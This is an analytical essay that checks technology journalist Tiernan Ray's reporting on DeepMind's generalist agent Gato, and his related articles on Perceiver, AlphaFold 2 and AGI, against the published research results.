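# Tiernan Ray on DeepMind's Gato and the claims made for generalist AI agents

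## What Gato was and what DeepMind said it showed

The news site ZDNet published *DeepMind's 'Gato' is mediocre, so why did they build it?*, an article by the technology journalist Tiernan Ray, on 14 May 2022. Ray has covered technology and business since 1994 and spent over a decade as a columnist at the financial magazine Barron's, according to the author page *About Tiernan Ray*. He asks why a leading AI laboratory would build a program that does many things, several of them poorly.

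DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had presented the program, Gato, two days earlier. Gato is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which training changes little by little to improve the outputs. DeepMind calls Gato a generalist agent, meaning that one network with one set of weights performs many kinds of task, including physical control. Gato could play Atari video games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

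Before Gato, most programs that played games or moved robots were trained for one task or one family of tasks. Researchers often reused a network's design from one game to the next, but they trained it afresh each time, so every game had separate weights. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) place some emphasis on this point in *A Generalist Agent*, the paper that describes Gato. They thought their work was new because it used a single set of weights for hundreds of vision, language and control tasks, in a modern network at scale.

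### Turning everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. In Gato, as in those models, the transformer takes a sequence of items and predicts the next item from the ones before it. The items are tokens. In a language model they are words and pieces of words, and DeepMind's idea was to write everything else down in the same form:

- Text becomes pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number.
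- Images become square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order.
- Button presses and other discrete choices become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint positions, turning forces and other continuous quantities go onto a scale from −1 to 1, which DeepMind divides into 1,024 equal bins. The bins have the numbers 32,000 to 33,023.

If a simulated joint should turn with a force of 0.3 on that scale, the value falls in bin 665 (counting from zero) and the token is 32,665. Each bin is about 0.002 wide, so rounding changes the value very little. Sensor readings can lie outside the scale, so DeepMind converts them with a logarithmic formula that preserves fine differences between small readings but loses some between large ones.

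Ray sums up the result by writing that words in a chat and movements in a block-stacking exercise are "all the same" to Gato. That is right about the transformer itself, with two qualifications. Image patches have no number in the vocabulary, and a small extra network converts their pixels into the internal form that the transformer works on. Training also treats what Gato observes differently from what it has to produce. For one sequence, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

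loss = − Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here s_l is the token at position l, and p is the probability the network assigned to that token given all the earlier ones. The factor m(l) is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is an image patch or another observation. A correct button press adds 0.69 to the loss if the network assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. A screen image adds nothing. Gato therefore learned which action or word tends to follow a given situation, but was not trained to predict what the screen would show next. Reed and colleagues mention predicting images as a possible direction for later work.

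Training took about four days on a 16-by-16 grid of Google's TPU chips. It ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in all.

### From screen image to button press

Tasks in the same family can have the same image format and controls, so the current observation does not always show which task Gato should perform. DeepMind's solution was to start some sequences with a prompt, a series of tokens taken from a recording of the task. A quarter of the training sequences began with one. Half of these prompts came from the end of an episode (one complete attempt at a task), when the goal has often been reached. When Reed and colleagues tested Gato on control tasks, they used a successful demonstration as the prompt by default.

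In Pong, for example, the sequence opens with the demonstration, followed by the game's first screen image. An image of 80 by 64 pixels, the size Reed and colleagues use in a worked example, yields 20 patches. These join the sequence, and a separator token marks the end of the observation. The transformer then computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one, such as the token for moving the paddle up. The software translates this token into a button press and sends it to the game. The game advances and supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats with the last button press now part of the sequence. For a simulated body with several joints, an action takes several tokens, which Gato produces one after another before the body moves.

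Gato's context window, the stretch of tokens it can take into account, is 1,024 tokens long, according to DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the blog post that announced the program. In the Pong example, each step uses 22 tokens (20 patches, a separator and a button press), so the window holds about 46 steps, split between the demonstration and the current game.

A prompt could indicate which familiar task Gato should perform. Ideally, Reed and colleagues write, Gato would also learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, but demonstrations were too long for enough of them to fit in its context window. For new tasks, the researchers instead fine-tuned Gato, training the finished network further on a small amount of data for the new task.

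### Where the training data came from

DeepMind counted 604 tasks, of which 596 are control tasks and eight are datasets of text or of images with text. Grouped by family, they look like this:

| Family | Tasks | Share of training sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind Lab (first-person tasks in 3D spaces) | 254 | 9.4% |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies and mechanisms, four versions) | 110 | 17.8% |
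| Atari games (two sets) | 79 | 19.5% |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot manipulation) | 45 | 9.0% |
| Modular RL (simulated walkers and hoppers) | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen (Atari-like games with generated levels) | 16 | 5.3% |
| DeepMind Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 1.7% |
| Sokoban puzzles and the simulated Playroom | 2 | 2.7% |
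| Block stacking in simulation | 1 | 1.3% |
| Block stacking with a real arm | 1 | 1.3% |
| Vision and language datasets | 8 | 14.7% |

The figure of 604 overstates the number of separate skills, because many of the tasks are variants of one another. The 110 Control Suite entries are about thirty tasks in several versions, some with exact physical measurements as input, some with images, and some with the physics of the body altered slightly or strongly. The 38 Modular RL tasks come from three simulated bodies with different sets of limbs removed. Only one of the 604 tasks took place in the physical world.

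Gato learned the control tasks from recordings of other programs. Most of those programs had learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. For each Atari game, DeepMind trained a specialist for 200 million steps and recorded roughly 20,000 of its episodes. The BabyAI recordings came from a built-in bot with access to information that an ordinary player lacks, and the recordings for the real robot arm came from an earlier DeepMind agent.

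Reed and colleagues then found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. The main Atari set contains 63,400 episodes for 51 games, far fewer than 20,000 per game, presumably in large part because of this filter.

Gato learned to produce the action that the specialist had taken in the same situation, a method called behaviour cloning. It did not play games or learn by trial and error during training, and no reward of its own affected its weights. This made training simple, because recordings of Pong and pages of English could go through the same procedure, but Gato could learn a control task only if somebody already had a competent program for it. Reed and colleagues say they chose the method for simplicity and that the same network could in principle be trained with reinforcement learning.

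### Why Gato was small

Gato has 1.18 billion parameters. PaLM, a language model that Google introduced the same year, has 540 billion, more than 450 times as many. DeepMind kept Gato small because of the robot arm.

Controlling the robot arm was one of Gato's 604 tasks, but its speed requirement set the size of the network for all of them. The arm takes a new command 20 times a second, which leaves 0.05 seconds for each decision, and a larger network needs longer to compute. Unlike a video game, the physical world can't be paused while the network computes. Even at its actual size, Gato overran the limit by about 0.01 seconds on the graphics cards in DeepMind's robots. The researchers had already sped it up by having the network produce all parts of a movement at once and by shortening its context length to 1, apparently a single moment. That probably left no room for a demonstration, so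 the arm seems to have worked from its current camera images and joint readings alone.

Reed and colleagues expected faster hardware to relax the limit on Gato's size and bigger versions to perform better. They were betting on scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its parameters, training data and computing power. Ray also gives the robot arm as the reason for Gato's size, and he reads the project largely as an argument for scaling. On his reading, a so-so generalist is worth building now if more computing power will make up for its shortcomings.

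### What the paper set out to test

In the paper, DeepMind hypothesized that it is possible to train an agent that is "generally capable" on a large number of tasks, and that such an agent can adapt to an even larger number with little extra data.

These are different claims. A network could do passably at 604 tasks because it had stored something useful about each of them, and still need as much data as an untrained network to learn a 605th. Adapting to a new task with little data depends on transfer, the effect that training on some tasks has on performance at others. Transfer can be positive or absent, or negative if the earlier training makes performance on the new task worse.

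To test for it, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated assembly job, foraging for apples in a 3D world, and the Atari game *Boxing*. They then fine-tuned networks with different training histories on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They also gave the real robot arm a new goal, stacking a blue block on a green one, although all its earlier data showed red on blue. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an adapted Gato is strictly a new network that started from the old one.

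Beyond the two-part hypothesis, DeepMind's researchers conjecture that scaling and more varied data would move such an agent "towards covering any task, behavior and embodiment of interest" (an embodiment is a body, real or simulated). Gato was trained in one size range on one training set, so it could provide only hints about whether this is true. They describe generalist models as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and DeepMind did not release Gato to any users.

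To put a number on "generally capable" they used an expert score, on which 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist that produced the training data for the task:

expert score = 100% × (Gato − random play) / (specialist − random play)

Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game, the specialist earns 4,200 and Gato averages 2,200. Gato scores 2,000 points more than random play and the specialist scores 4,000 more, so Gato's expert score is 50%. The researchers averaged Gato's results over 50 attempts at each task. For the specialist, they used its best average over a run of episodes, so that a single lucky game could not set the standard.

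The expert score compares Gato with specialist programs, not with people. In seven of the 51 main Atari games, the specialist played worse than the average human, so even a score of 100% would be below human level. In DeepMind Lab, the specialist was a single program that had trained on 18 tasks and then produced the recordings for all the levels, most of which it had never practised. A high score on one of those unpractised levels may mean only that Gato matched a program that was also new to the level. Reed and colleagues showed samples of Gato's chat and image captions, which have no expert score.

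In a tweet that Ray quotes, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called Gato "Our most general agent yet!!" This compares Gato's breadth with that of DeepMind's earlier agents. Hassabis did not say that Gato was good at each task or that it would adapt to new ones. He also did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Others soon brought AGI into the argument over Gato. Ray follows the quotation by saying that "the only catch" is Gato's weakness on several tasks. Both can be right, since DeepMind's most general agent may still do worse than specialist programs on most of its tasks.

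## Ray's verdict checked against Gato's results

Early in *DeepMind's 'Gato' is mediocre, so why did they build it?*, Ray says Gato does "a so-so job at a lot of things." He supports this with four judgements: Gato controls a robot arm better than a dedicated program does, writes captions that are in many cases "quite poor", chats at a "similarly mediocre" level, and plays Atari games worse than most programs built for them. He then explains why DeepMind built it anyway, reports some of the dangers its researchers raised, and ends with robotics.

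Ray gives no scores for any of the four tasks. DeepMind published figures for the robot arm and Atari, and samples of the captions and chat, so readers can check all four of his judgements.

### The robot arm

Ray's one favourable judgement has the weakest support. He doesn't say which result he means, but the most likely one is from a test in which the robot arm had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The blocks came in five sets of three, with shapes that weren't in the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of its attempts. The program that Lee, Devin and colleagues developed at DeepMind for this task (*Beyond Pick-and-Place*, 2021) succeeded in 49%. Reed and colleagues call the two "comparable".

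Like Gato, the dedicated program learned by copying recordings of successful attempts. Lee and colleagues trained it twice, from different random starting points, and tested each version 200 times on each set of blocks. Gato also had 200 attempts per set. The success rates were:

| Block set | Gato | Dedicated program, version 1 | Dedicated program, version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.5% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
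| 2 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 37.0% | 41.5% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Average | 50.2% | 48.2% | 49.8% |

Gato leads the dedicated program by 1.2 percentage points. The two versions of the dedicated program differ by 1.6 points, although they had the same design and data.

The sampling error can also be worked out directly. If a program's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, luck typically moves the measured rate by about

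standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Gato's standard error on block set 3 is √(0.505 × 0.495 / 200), or 3.5 points. Averaging over the five sets reduces it to about 1.5 points. The dedicated program had twice as many attempts in all, so its standard error is about 1.0 points. The standard error of the gap between them is √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8 points, which is larger than the measured gap of 1.2 points. If the two programs were equally good, luck in the attempts would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about half the time. This estimate leaves out luck in training, which probably explains much of the 12.5-point difference between the two versions on block set 2.

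The comparison isn't quite equal either. Gato had about 387,000 successful simulated attempts to copy as well as some 15,000 real ones, while the dedicated program copied 14,381 real ones. So even a clear lead for Gato would not have shown that its other tasks helped it stack blocks.

A different dedicated program from the same project reached 55.6%. That is 5.4 points above Gato, or about three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The program learned from failed attempts as well as successful ones, giving more weight to movements that seemed to improve the chance of success. Ray's claim is true only if he had another test in mind, in which a fine-tuned Gato easily beat a program trained from scratch on a new stacking goal. But Ray is describing the generalist Gato, not a fine-tuned version.

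Still, 50% is not a bad result. Four people whom Lee and colleagues hired to try the task in simulation with a game pad succeeded 46.6% of the time. A hand-written program that the researchers had tuned on the five test sets succeeded 51.2% of the time on the real arm.

### Atari games

Ray is right about Atari. Reed and colleagues report that Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 main games and scored more than twice the human average in 11. The specialist agents that supplied its training data still outperformed it.

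The researchers also trained a network of the same size on the Atari recordings alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games. In the other seven, the specialists had played below human level, so the network had no superhuman play to copy. It therefore did as well on this measure as its data allowed, while Gato beat the average human in 21 fewer games.

Both networks learned by imitation and both had 1.18 billion parameters, so neither the method nor the size explains the difference. The 51 Atari games supplied only 9.5% of Gato's training sequences, and Gato used the same weights for all its other tasks. It may have had too little Atari data, or too little capacity left for Atari, and the comparison can't separate the two. Reed and colleagues suggest that the gap might close with a larger network, or with reinforcement learning that uses the rewards in the recordings as well as the moves.

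Ray also quotes, without comment, DeepMind's researchers saying that Gato's skills include the ability to "outperform humans at playing Atari games." Gato outperforms them in fewer than half of the games.

### Captions and chat

Reed and colleagues printed the first three captions that Gato produced for each of the first ten photographs in a held-out set, without picking the best. Some errors are obvious even without the pictures, because captions of the same photograph contradict one another. Gato described one photograph as a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in the middle of a road, and a truck parked by rocks. In another, a man is holding a banana, a slice of cake or a plate of food, depending on the caption. Other captions agree, such as the three for one photograph that all describe children or boys eating pizza.

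So "in many cases quite poor" is a fair description of the samples. But the software sampled the words with a good deal of randomness, so Gato's single most likely caption for each photograph would probably have been better.

The chat samples are weaker evidence, since the researchers chose them by hand and presumably left out worse ones. Even so, they write that Gato's replies are usually relevant but often "superficial or factually incorrect", and that scaling would probably help. On the paper's first page, Gato correctly gives Paris as the capital of France, but when the user asks for a poem, it replies that it doesn't know exactly what to write. The researchers call both the chat and the captions "rudimentary", which is at least as harsh as Ray's "mediocre".

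### What Ray left out

Atari games, the real robot arm, and the text and image datasets make up fewer than 90 of Gato's 604 tasks. Ray doesn't discuss the results on the other 500 or so, nor does he mention DeepMind's main summary figure: Gato scored above 50% of expert score on more than 450 tasks. (Reed and colleagues give this as a share of all 604, although the eight text and image datasets have no expert score.)

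Gato did well on BabyAI, where a program follows written instructions in a grid world. It scored over 80% on all but three of the 46 levels, where it scored 59%, 74% and 75%. The 75% was on BossLevel, the hardest level. Two published programs had scored 77% and 90% on BossLevel after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations. Gato's training set had about 100,000 BabyAI recordings per level on average, though practice on one level may well have helped on others.

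In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato exceeded 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. Reed and colleagues also trained a network with 79 million parameters, a fifteenth of Gato's size, on Meta-World alone. It succeeded in 96.6% of its attempts across all 50 Meta-World tasks. This success rate isn't directly comparable with Gato's percentages of expert score, but a much smaller network could clearly learn the tasks.

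The results were more uneven on the standard version of the Control Suite, which has simulated bodies and mechanisms. Gato scored above 80% on 18 of the 30 tasks and below 50% on nine.

In judging whether "mediocre" is fair, it matters that Gato was always likely to score somewhat below 100% of expert performance, because every error in copying a specialist lowers the score. This isn't a strict ceiling, since an imitator can outperform the agent it copies if its training data leaves out that agent's failures. The dedicated stacking program reached 49% by copying only the successes of an agent that succeeded 32.6% of the time. But DeepMind measured Gato against each specialist's best sustained performance, which left Gato less room to exceed 100%.

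Compared with specialist agents, Gato is mediocre on Atari and some of the Control Suite, but Ray's verdict is too harsh for BabyAI and most of Meta-World. Comparison with specialists is also an odd way to judge the project as a whole. DeepMind wanted to know whether one network could learn hundreds of such different tasks at all, and its researchers knew of no similar network to compare it with.

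Ray's summary is more defensible than his selection of evidence. "A so-so job at a lot of things" reasonably describes the figure he left out, since a score of 50% is only halfway from random play to the specialist's performance, and Gato fell short of that on roughly a quarter of its tasks.

Other outlets read the results in much the same way. *Deepmind*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, says that Gato solves many tasks but "none of them really well", and lists controlling robot arms among the things it does no better than other systems. In *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported the 450 tasks, described the robot result as comparable to the specialized program's, and called Gato "an impressive engineering feat". Its writers were more interested in whether Gato could generalize to new tasks than in one giant network doing the work of 600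 small ones.

### Why build it

Ray answers the question in his headline by citing precedent and the expectation that more computing power will make up for Gato's weaknesses. He attributes both reasons to DeepMind's researchers.

The precedent comes from the AI researcher Richard Sutton, whom Ray quotes as writing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This supports Gato less directly than it may seem to, because a general method is a way of learning that works on many problems, and it can be used to train a separate network for each one. DeepMind trained the Atari specialists this way, applying the same kind of trial-and-error learning to each game separately.

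For the expectation about computing power, Ray points to a comparison of three sizes of Gato, in which the larger networks scored higher.

But Reed and colleagues also give practical reasons that Ray omits. A single network spares researchers from designing a new one for each kind of task, and it can learn from any data they can turn into a sequence. The most concrete reason is that recordings of robots are scarce, and a laboratory has to collect new ones and train again whenever it changes its hardware. Reed and colleagues argue that this is "precisely why" the field needs a generalist that can adapt to a new body with little data. This answers Ray's question better than the precedent does, because it gives a mediocre generalist a use. The fine-tuning tests examine whether Gato could adapt in this way, but Ray doesn't report their results.

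Ray makes a small error when he writes that a transformer models the probability of an element given "the elements that surround it". Some transformers do this, filling in a missing word from the words on both sides, but Gato and GPT-3 use only the elements that come before. The difference matters for a program that acts, because when Gato chooses a button press in Pong, the next screen image doesn't exist yet.

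### The dangers

Ray asks whether a generalist might be more dangerous than other AI programs, and calls this "an interesting future question". He reports three points from the researchers' discussion of risk. People might treat a robot as if it were human and trust it when it is malfunctioning, or bad actors might exploit it. Behaviour learned in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, might cause harm in another. The safety of such transfer may need substantial new research.

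Ray's quotations are accurate, but he changes the reasoning behind the first point. He suggests that a program's ability to handle many tasks may lead laypeople to imagine that it adapts as a human does. Reed and colleagues attribute the misplaced trust to the robot's body, so their warning would apply equally to a robot that did only one task.

Ray then turns to the paper's model card, a short standard summary of what an AI program is, what it does and what affects its operation. Former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues devised the format. Ray adds that, by Mitchell's account, Google forced her out for supporting her colleague Timnit Gebru.

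Ray leaves out several of Reed and colleagues' broader warnings. They write that the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents are underdeveloped and need more research before anyone deploys such agents. They add that technical AGI safety, research on keeping very capable AI systems under control and acting as people intend, "may also become more challenging" with generalist agents that operate in many bodies. They therefore consider it especially important that such agents learn what people prefer and account for their own uncertainty. Even then, the researchers expect that unforeseen circumstances or limited oversight could lead to harm.

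In the sentence on AGI safety, DeepMind's researchers warn about a class of future systems, without claiming that Gato was AGI or close to it. Still, they connect generalist agents with AGI in the paper itself, which a reader wouldn't learn from Ray's article.

Ray probably saw the sentence. The paper has three versions, dated 12 May, 19 May and 11 November 2022, and his article came out five days before the second. The sentence is in the second version, and the passages on risk that Ray quoted match that version word for word, which suggests that the discussion changed little, if at all, from the first. The scores in the second version are also the same as in the final one. Ray can't be faulted for ignoring the separate section on Gato's limitations, such as its short context window, because Reed and colleagues added it only in November.

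### The step toward robotics

Ray ends by placing Gato in a wider trend toward large, general models. His examples are Perceiver, an earlier DeepMind network for several kinds of data; the language model PaLM; and data2vec, a Meta program for images, speech and text. Gato seems new to him because it is meant to bring AI developed for other purposes into robotics. He concludes that one could consider Gato an important step toward solving robotics, which he calls AI's most difficult problem.

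The intention wasn't entirely new, since Lee and colleagues had already put a transformer into the stacking program that Gato was compared against. Gato went further by controlling the robot arm with the same weights it used to play Atari games and write captions.

The robot result matters more to this conclusion than to any other part of the article. A clear win over the dedicated program would have been some reason to think that generalists make better robot controllers. A tie gives weaker support, showing only that one network could take on hundreds of other tasks and still stack blocks about as well as a program built for stacking. The tie also covers only one task and one type of arm, so Ray's "important step" depends mostly on what larger versions of Gato might do.

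## How the Gato article compares with Ray's other reporting on DeepMind

In July 2021, ten months before Gato, Ray had already described a DeepMind network as a step toward something larger. The headline of his ZDNet article *Google's Supermodel* calls the network, Perceiver, "a step on the road" to a machine that could process anything. The blogger Bill Benzon (2021) shared the article on 9 July and asked how long that road was and how many steps would come after Perceiver. Ray answers neither question, but he describes in some detail what Perceiver lacked.

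### Perceiver and the million-task model

Ray measures Perceiver against a goal that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, set out at a chip conference in 2020: a single model that could perform thousands or millions of tasks. Dean hoped such a model would also learn faster and from less data.

Researchers had mostly designed different networks for images, sound and 3D scans before *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) adapted the transformer to handle all three. The main obstacle was the size of the input. A transformer normally compares every item with every other item, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 items, requires about 2.5 billion comparisons. (Ray writes 244 by 244, apparently a slip.) Perceiver instead keeps a short internal summary, compares the pixels only with the entries in that summary, and does most of its remaining work on the summary alone. With 500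 entries, comparing the pixels with the summary would take about 25 million comparisons, a hundredth as many.

Ray also calls it "really kind of a cheat" that Jaegle and colleagues tagged each pixel with Fourier features, which are numbers computed from its coordinates. This was Perceiver's other main technique. A transformer has no built-in information about where pixels are, so without the tags its answer would stay the same if somebody shuffled the picture. Ray objects that the tags gave special knowledge of images to a network meant to work without it. In support, he cites the paper's finding that a version that had to learn the positions did much worse than two standard image networks.

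"Cheat" still seems too strong, since language models also get information about word order, and Gato got the row and column of each image patch. But the tags weaken the claim that one design suits any kind of data, and Jaegle and colleagues left open whether a later version could work without them.

Ray reports where specialised programs still did better than Perceiver. In a test of recognising objects from 2,000 points in space, Perceiver fell far short of PointNet++, a network that Charles Qi and colleagues at Stanford had built for such data in 2017. In a test of recognising sounds in video clips, Perceiver beat most programs, but not one from Facebook that combined sound and picture.

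On ImageNet, the classic image recognition test, Ray calls Perceiver "better than" the two standard networks, while its designers wrote "comparable to" in their abstract. Despite his scepticism, he was later also more generous about Gato's robot arm than DeepMind's own researchers were.

Ray's reservation about Perceiver that is most relevant to Gato is about transfer, which he calls synergy. If Dean was right, a model that learned from images should also get better at sound, but Ray saw no "apparent synergy" between Perceiver's kinds of data. He also saw no sign that it needed less data than other networks, and its designers warned of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning what they have in common.

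Ray attributes the missing synergy mostly to the tests, all of which researchers had designed for single-purpose networks. A simpler reason is that Jaegle and colleagues trained Perceiver separately for each test, so the version that recognised 3D objects had not been trained on photographs. Perceiver was one design with several sets of weights, so Gato, with its single set, was a much better test of Dean's idea. Ray had asked for roughly this kind of test in 2021, so it is odd that he passed over Gato's fine-tuning results.

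### AlphaFold 2

Later in July 2021 Ray wrote about AlphaFold 2, a very different program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules it is made of. AlphaFold 2 had won an international prediction contest in 2020 with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, and DeepMind had just explained how it worked in the journal *Nature*. Most of his article, *DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reveal*, is about why the new version needed a new design.

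The first AlphaFold, which won the same contest in 2018, used a convolutional network, a type that finds small local patterns and combines them into larger ones. The network had to produce a map of the distances between amino acids, which were unknown. Ray has this backwards when he says that it studied such a map, but he explains the network's weakness correctly. Two amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up side by side in the folded protein, and a network that works outward from local patterns can easily miss the connection.

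AlphaFold 2 replaced the convolutions with attention, the main mechanism in transformers, which can relate any two positions directly. One part of the program works back and forth between a graph of how the amino acids relate to one another and a collection of similar sequences from other proteins. Another part starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates them into place. The program feeds the result back into itself several times to refine it. DeepMind trained the whole program together, from the sequence to the finished shape.

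Ray calls AlphaFold 2 "a stunning achievement". His one reservation is that it doesn't explain why proteins fold as they do. The forces are fairly simple, he writes, since charges attract or repel and some amino acids avoid water, but it remains unclear why they produce shapes so hard to predict. He suggests researchers may have to study the program itself to find out.

### How far the resemblance goes

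On the same five points, the articles compare like this:

| | Perceiver, July 2021 | AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Gato, May 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main material | The paper, with earlier remarks by Dean | The paper, its supplement and a blog post | The paper, with a tweet by Hassabis |
| Comparison with specialists | Loses to two that Ray identifies | Is a specialist, and beat its rivals | Worse at Atari, better with a robot arm; no scores |
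| Outside experts assessing the program | None | None | None |
| Praise | "Intriguing" test results | "A stunning achievement" | Possibly an important step toward solving robotics |
| Question left open | Whether kinds of data help one another | Why proteins fold as they do | Whether generalists are more dangerous |

Ray worked mainly from DeepMind's own papers each time, so he could explain the programs in more detail than most news coverage would and use the researchers' admissions against their larger claims. But he also depended on the comparisons DeepMind chose to make. A roboticist could have told him whether stacking blocks successfully half the time was a good result. Dean did speak to ZDNet, but he worked for Google and was talking about a future model, before Perceiver was made public.

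Relying on the paper didn't always keep Ray up to date, either. He writes that DeepMind unveiled Perceiver "this week", although InfoQ's *Perceiver* (2021) had described it in April. He may have learned of the paper through the conference where it was due in July.

Ray admired Perceiver and Gato but pointed out that specialists do better. His doubts were about performance, specifically how much a network loses by being general. His complaint about AlphaFold 2, a specialist that won, was about explanation, and he could have made it even if the program had predicted every protein perfectly.

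That leaves two articles, which are weak evidence of a pattern. The Perceiver article is also the better of the two, because it identifies the programs that won and reports what happened without the Fourier features, so a reader can see how Ray reached his judgement. The Gato article gives a harsher verdict with less evidence. Still, Ray had called AlphaFold 2 stunning, so he was evidently willing to praise DeepMind, and "mediocre" probably reflects his view of Gato's results rather than general hostility to the laboratory.

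### LeCun and Marcus on human-level AI

None of these articles discusses human-level AI. Ray covered the subject in September 2022 in ZDNet's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun had recently published a position paper on how machines might reach human-level intelligence. Neither man mentions Gato or Nando de Freitas, the DeepMind researcher whose remarks on scaling had helped start the argument over AGI.

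One of the views LeCun attacked nevertheless fits Gato closely. He said some people think scaling is enough, so they turn text, video and everything else into tokens and train gigantic transformers to make predictions, "and somehow AI will emerge out of this." LeCun agreed that networks improve as they grow, and thought any machine with common sense would have to be big, but he considered scaling necessary and not sufficient. He compared relying on it to building a ladder to reach the moon.

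The missing piece, in his view, was a world model, the part of a system that predicts how a situation will develop. He thought a machine should learn this mostly by watching. It could then plan by imagining a series of actions, predicting the outcome and adjusting the actions until the prediction came as close as possible to its goal. Engineers had used the same principle around 1960 to compute rocket trajectories.

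LeCun proposed a network that first reduces a scene to an internal description, leaving out details that are irrelevant or too hard to predict, and then makes its predictions about that description. A self-driving car, for example, has to anticipate other cars and a child running after a ball, but would waste effort predicting how the leaves on nearby trees will move.

Gato was not trained to make this kind of prediction, and it imitated recordings, whereas LeCun wanted an explicit objective to drive a machine's behaviour. A larger Gato with the same training would not have met his objection. But LeCun had no working system of the kind he was describing, so it is unclear whether Gato needed to meet it.

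DeepMind comes up in the interview when LeCun criticises its researcher David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. LeCun sums up Silver's position as "reward is enough" and replies that people learn mostly by observing, and that reinforcement learning would end up as "a cherry on the cake."

These are LeCun's opinions, though the article's headline makes it easy to attribute them to Ray. The headline's claim that most of today's approaches "will never lead to true intelligence" is also a little stronger than what LeCun says in the interview, where he allows that large transformers may be one component of an intelligent system. Ray argues the other side for part of the interview, telling LeCun that the industry will go on scaling because "that crank really works", and that developers of self-driving cars may not care about common sense if the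 car can see pedestrians. LeCun concedes that such cars may be possible, but expects them to need enormous amounts of engineering and to remain somewhat brittle. He has kept his broader position. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted him calling the expectation that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of deep learning, answered LeCun in a second interview with Ray, *AI critic Gary Marcus* (October 2022). In the earlier interview, LeCun had falsely said that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI, and Ray had printed the claim without checking it. Ray added a list of Marcus's papers to the LeCun interview and apologised to Marcus in the new one. In a separate essay, *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus accused LeCun of failing to credit him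 for criticisms he had made years earlier, although Marcus thought that LeCun had probably reached them independently.

The two critics agreed that scaling alone would not be enough. Marcus, not Ray, brought up de Freitas, recalling his statement that "the game is over" and that AGI was just a matter of scaling. Marcus cared about what he called adaptive intelligence, meaning that a machine could do creditable work on an unfamiliar problem after a little explanation, as an undergraduate intern can. In October 2022 he said that no such machine existed.

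Marcus and LeCun disagreed about the remedy. Marcus wanted more built-in structure and use of symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can reason with. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used formal logic to describe what people know about containers, such as that coffee will leak from a cup with holes in it. LeCun wanted machines to learn nearly all of this. Marcus admitted that he didn't think his theory of containers was right, and that nobody knew how to combine the advantages of learning and symbols.

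Ray makes his bluntest remark on the subject in his introduction to *AI critic Gary Marcus*, where he writes that AI is "at an impasse, with no clear direction" to the kind of intelligence researchers have always dreamed of. He writes this in his own voice, but it is hard to know how much is his own judgement, because Marcus says in the same interview that the field is stuck, and four days later Ray attributed that opinion to Marcus.

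### Ray's own view of AGI

Ray's position is easier to identify in his essay *AI's true goal may no longer be intelligence* (28 October 2022). He argues that AI has become so useful to industry that fewer and fewer people care whether it is intelligent. His two main examples are AlphaFold and GPT-3. The year before, he had wanted to know why proteins fold as they do, and in this essay he worries that the whole field might say, "If it works, why ask why?"

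Ray sees both attitudes in Hassabis. In a 2019 talk, Hassabis said that DeepMind was looking for "a meta-solution to solve other problems". When DeepMind found an improved method for matrix multiplication in 2022, he praised its usefulness and made no claim about intelligence. Gato would have been an obvious example of the broader ambition, but Ray doesn't mention it.

In the ZDNet essay, Ray addresses AGI directly, writing that most scholars would agree that AGI, "if it even makes sense as a term, is by no means close". He is criticising a magazine article by a technology executive and a retired general, which he says wildly exaggerates what AI programs can do. He cites no survey for the claim about scholars, and the two he had just interviewed were both sceptics. Marcus had told him that there was "a real schism in the field" over scaling, and that Marcus and LeCun were in some sense in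 the minority. Ray's claim about most scholars needed more support than he gave it, although a researcher in 2022 could believe in scaling and still think that AGI was far off.

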